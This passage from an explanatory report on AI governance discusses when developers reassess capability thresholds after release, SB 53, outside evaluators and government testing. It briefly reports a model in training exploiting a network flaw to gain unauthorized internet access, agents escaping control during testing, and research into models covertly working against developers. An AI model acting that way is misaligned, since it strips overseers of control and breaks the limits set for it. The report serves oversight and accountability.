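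This estimate could be too low. UK AISI found that recent models make much better use of large token budgets than older ones, so methods that added 18 points to an old model may add more to a new one. Points may also be easier to gain in some parts of the scale than in others. The developer should therefore repeat the exercise with several old models and use the largest gain. Outsiders could check the result, since they have the old weights too.

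A developer could also host a model for six months before publishing its weights, and spend that time trying new techniques and watching for misuse. This would catch some improvements that people find soon after release, while the developer could still decide not to publish. It wouldn't protect against methods invented years later, and customers who need their own copy would have to wait.

### What should reopen a verdict

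Companies' safety policies often specify when to test a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives examples such as before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's two frameworks are more specific about what could warrant reassessing a model.

| Event | Why the old verdict may no longer hold | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or integrations | The model may be able to complete a step it used to fail | Update the model's report if they materially increase risk |
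| Further training by OpenAI | The model may have new abilities | Update the report if capabilities materially change |
| Fine-tuning access | Customers can teach the model | New assessment if the old one is out of date |
| Published weights | Anyone can alter the model, and nobody can recall it | New assessment if the old one is out of date |
| A serious incident | The model may have done something that tests missed | Update the report if the incident undermines the case for accepting the risk |
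| A better scaffold built by an outsider | The same model may now finish longer tasks | No specific rule |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets the rules for updating reports on models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI updates a report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks, and it reassesses the risk first. An outsider's scaffold could meet this condition, but OpenAI would have to hear about it and consider the improvement it brings large enough.

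OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The first exemption is ambiguous because a better scaffold can let people do more with a model without changing its parameters. The six-month check may also miss a smaller model rated below the threshold, since it may never have been among the company's most capable.

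The framework's one example of a safety margin is OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out. A numerical margin would be more useful after release. If a model scored 15 points below the dangerous level and a new scaffold added 10, the developer would know that only five points were left and that it should look for further gains before someone else found them.

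OpenAI has a separate plan for incidents. It may learn of one from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. It then looks for the cause, decides whether the law requires a report and, if so, sends one to the authorities by the deadline.

### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some of these promises enforceable. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and they must report critical safety incidents to the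 state's Office of Emergency Services.

A customer's new scaffold probably wouldn't count as a modified version, so it wouldn't trigger a new report. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b probably took less than a tenth of that, judging by the chip-hours OpenAI reported. Open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released, can therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

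The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI's May framework sorts models into three risk tiers in each of four categories, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which draws on reporting by Fortune. The group says OpenAI published no such tiers for the June preview of GPT-5.6, the full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. A violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

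OpenAI disputes the accusation and says it complies with the law. It rated these models under its Preparedness Framework, and readers can partly translate those ratings into tiers because High and Critical in cyber and biology closely match the upper two. The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, so readers can't infer a tier for that risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The complaint identifies a risk for which outsiders had no published tier to check, but it doesn't show that any model was more dangerous than OpenAI had said.

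The Midas Project could spot the missing tiers because system cards are public, but other breaches may leave no public trace. Legislators removed third-party audits from SB 53 shortly before it passed. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* predicted that detecting breaches would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up, and that published safety policies could be useful in lawsuits.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company replied, in CBS News' *California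 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. Because they concern OpenAI's conduct during testing, a ruling may not settle whether a company is liable for harm done with a model it had rated below a threshold.

### Reviewing a model together with its safeguards

In its post of 18 November on managing risk from training to deployment, OpenAI treats a model's safety as dependent on what the model can access. During research, OpenAI keeps frontier models off the live internet and can stop further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. When its employees start using a model, they can give it access to the internet, Slack and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. At public release, it must also guard against misuse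 by large numbers of people.

An incident on 20 September shows why OpenAI reviews the safeguards as well as the model. A model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to gain limited, unauthorized internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. No capability score had changed, but the network restrictions were weaker than the company had thought.

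OpenAI can repeat this kind of joint review for as long as it hosts a model. Once it publishes the weights, it no longer controls which safeguards are used with copies of the model, so it would have to judge the model as if there were no safeguards.

### Who should judge

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements in detail.

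| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; the scope of a second assessment is still open |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
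| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI rated a model's capabilities correctly. The closest to such a check is a second assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027, which should include information on how test results affect release decisions.

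Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more staff.

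Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's in June, when OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

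Governments could also judge the remaining risk. In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised a testing framework by early August but has kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Taking part is voluntary, and neither the company nor the government has to publish the results or say that a review took place. OpenAI submitted Astra, and Altman called the process "productive".

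The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. A columnist at Semafor agreed that secret testing doesn't inspire confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or cars that way. But he thought the government didn't yet have much of a method to hide, and that the real purpose was to get a head start in understanding new cyber capabilities. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since published questions can end up in training data. Hiding the standard a model has to meet is much harder to justify, because the public then can't tell from a successful review how safe the model is.

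Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. If so, it would miss many of the models whose release depends on scoring below a threshold, and all the Chinese open-weight ones.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. It later proposed shared limits on AI capability, with companies showing that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass one, but left open who would enforce this. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which has weaknesses that matter after release. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.

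Public institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. CAISI and UK AISI both tested GLM-5.2 after its release. They could retest the most widely used open models every six months with the newest methods and publish the results. If a model had become dangerous, they could warn defenders and show other developers how much margin to leave below the threshold, though they couldn't recall the model.

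### Forecasts that could be checked

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the first very large event to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model.

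Different versions of that event would bear on thresholds in different ways:

| What happens | What it would suggest about thresholds |
|---|---|
| The attacker gets crucial help from a model rated below its developer's lowest threshold, and couldn't have got it elsewhere | Strong evidence against relying on them |
| The attacker uses an open model that its developer had rated above a threshold | The rating was useful, but the developer should not have published the model |
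| The attacker gets past strong safeguards on a closed model rated above a threshold | Evidence against the safeguards and against Casper's forecast, but not against below-threshold ratings |
| Testers keep applying new methods to old models rated below, and the models stay below | Growing evidence for relying on them |

Both sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as harm. An attack that killed 60 people would fit Casper's forecast, but a defender could say that OpenAI had set its High and Critical thresholds to prevent much larger harms.

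Casper also said that the trends suggest "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now". This forecast is too vague to score, because two years without incident would be compatible with it. His cyber forecast is much easier to check. He said that open models usually trail closed ones by about six months, so an open model might match the cyber capabilities of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

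UK AISI could test that by running the open model and Sol on the same simulated networks with the same token budget. If the open model matched Sol, the result would confirm the forecast but wouldn't by itself be evidence against thresholds. OpenAI rated Sol High, so if the open model's developer had rated its own model below an equivalent level, the match would be strong evidence that the developer's tests had missed something. If the developer had rated the model at that level and published it anyway, the tests would have worked. If the developer had set no threshold at all, the case would show only that some developers don't use them.
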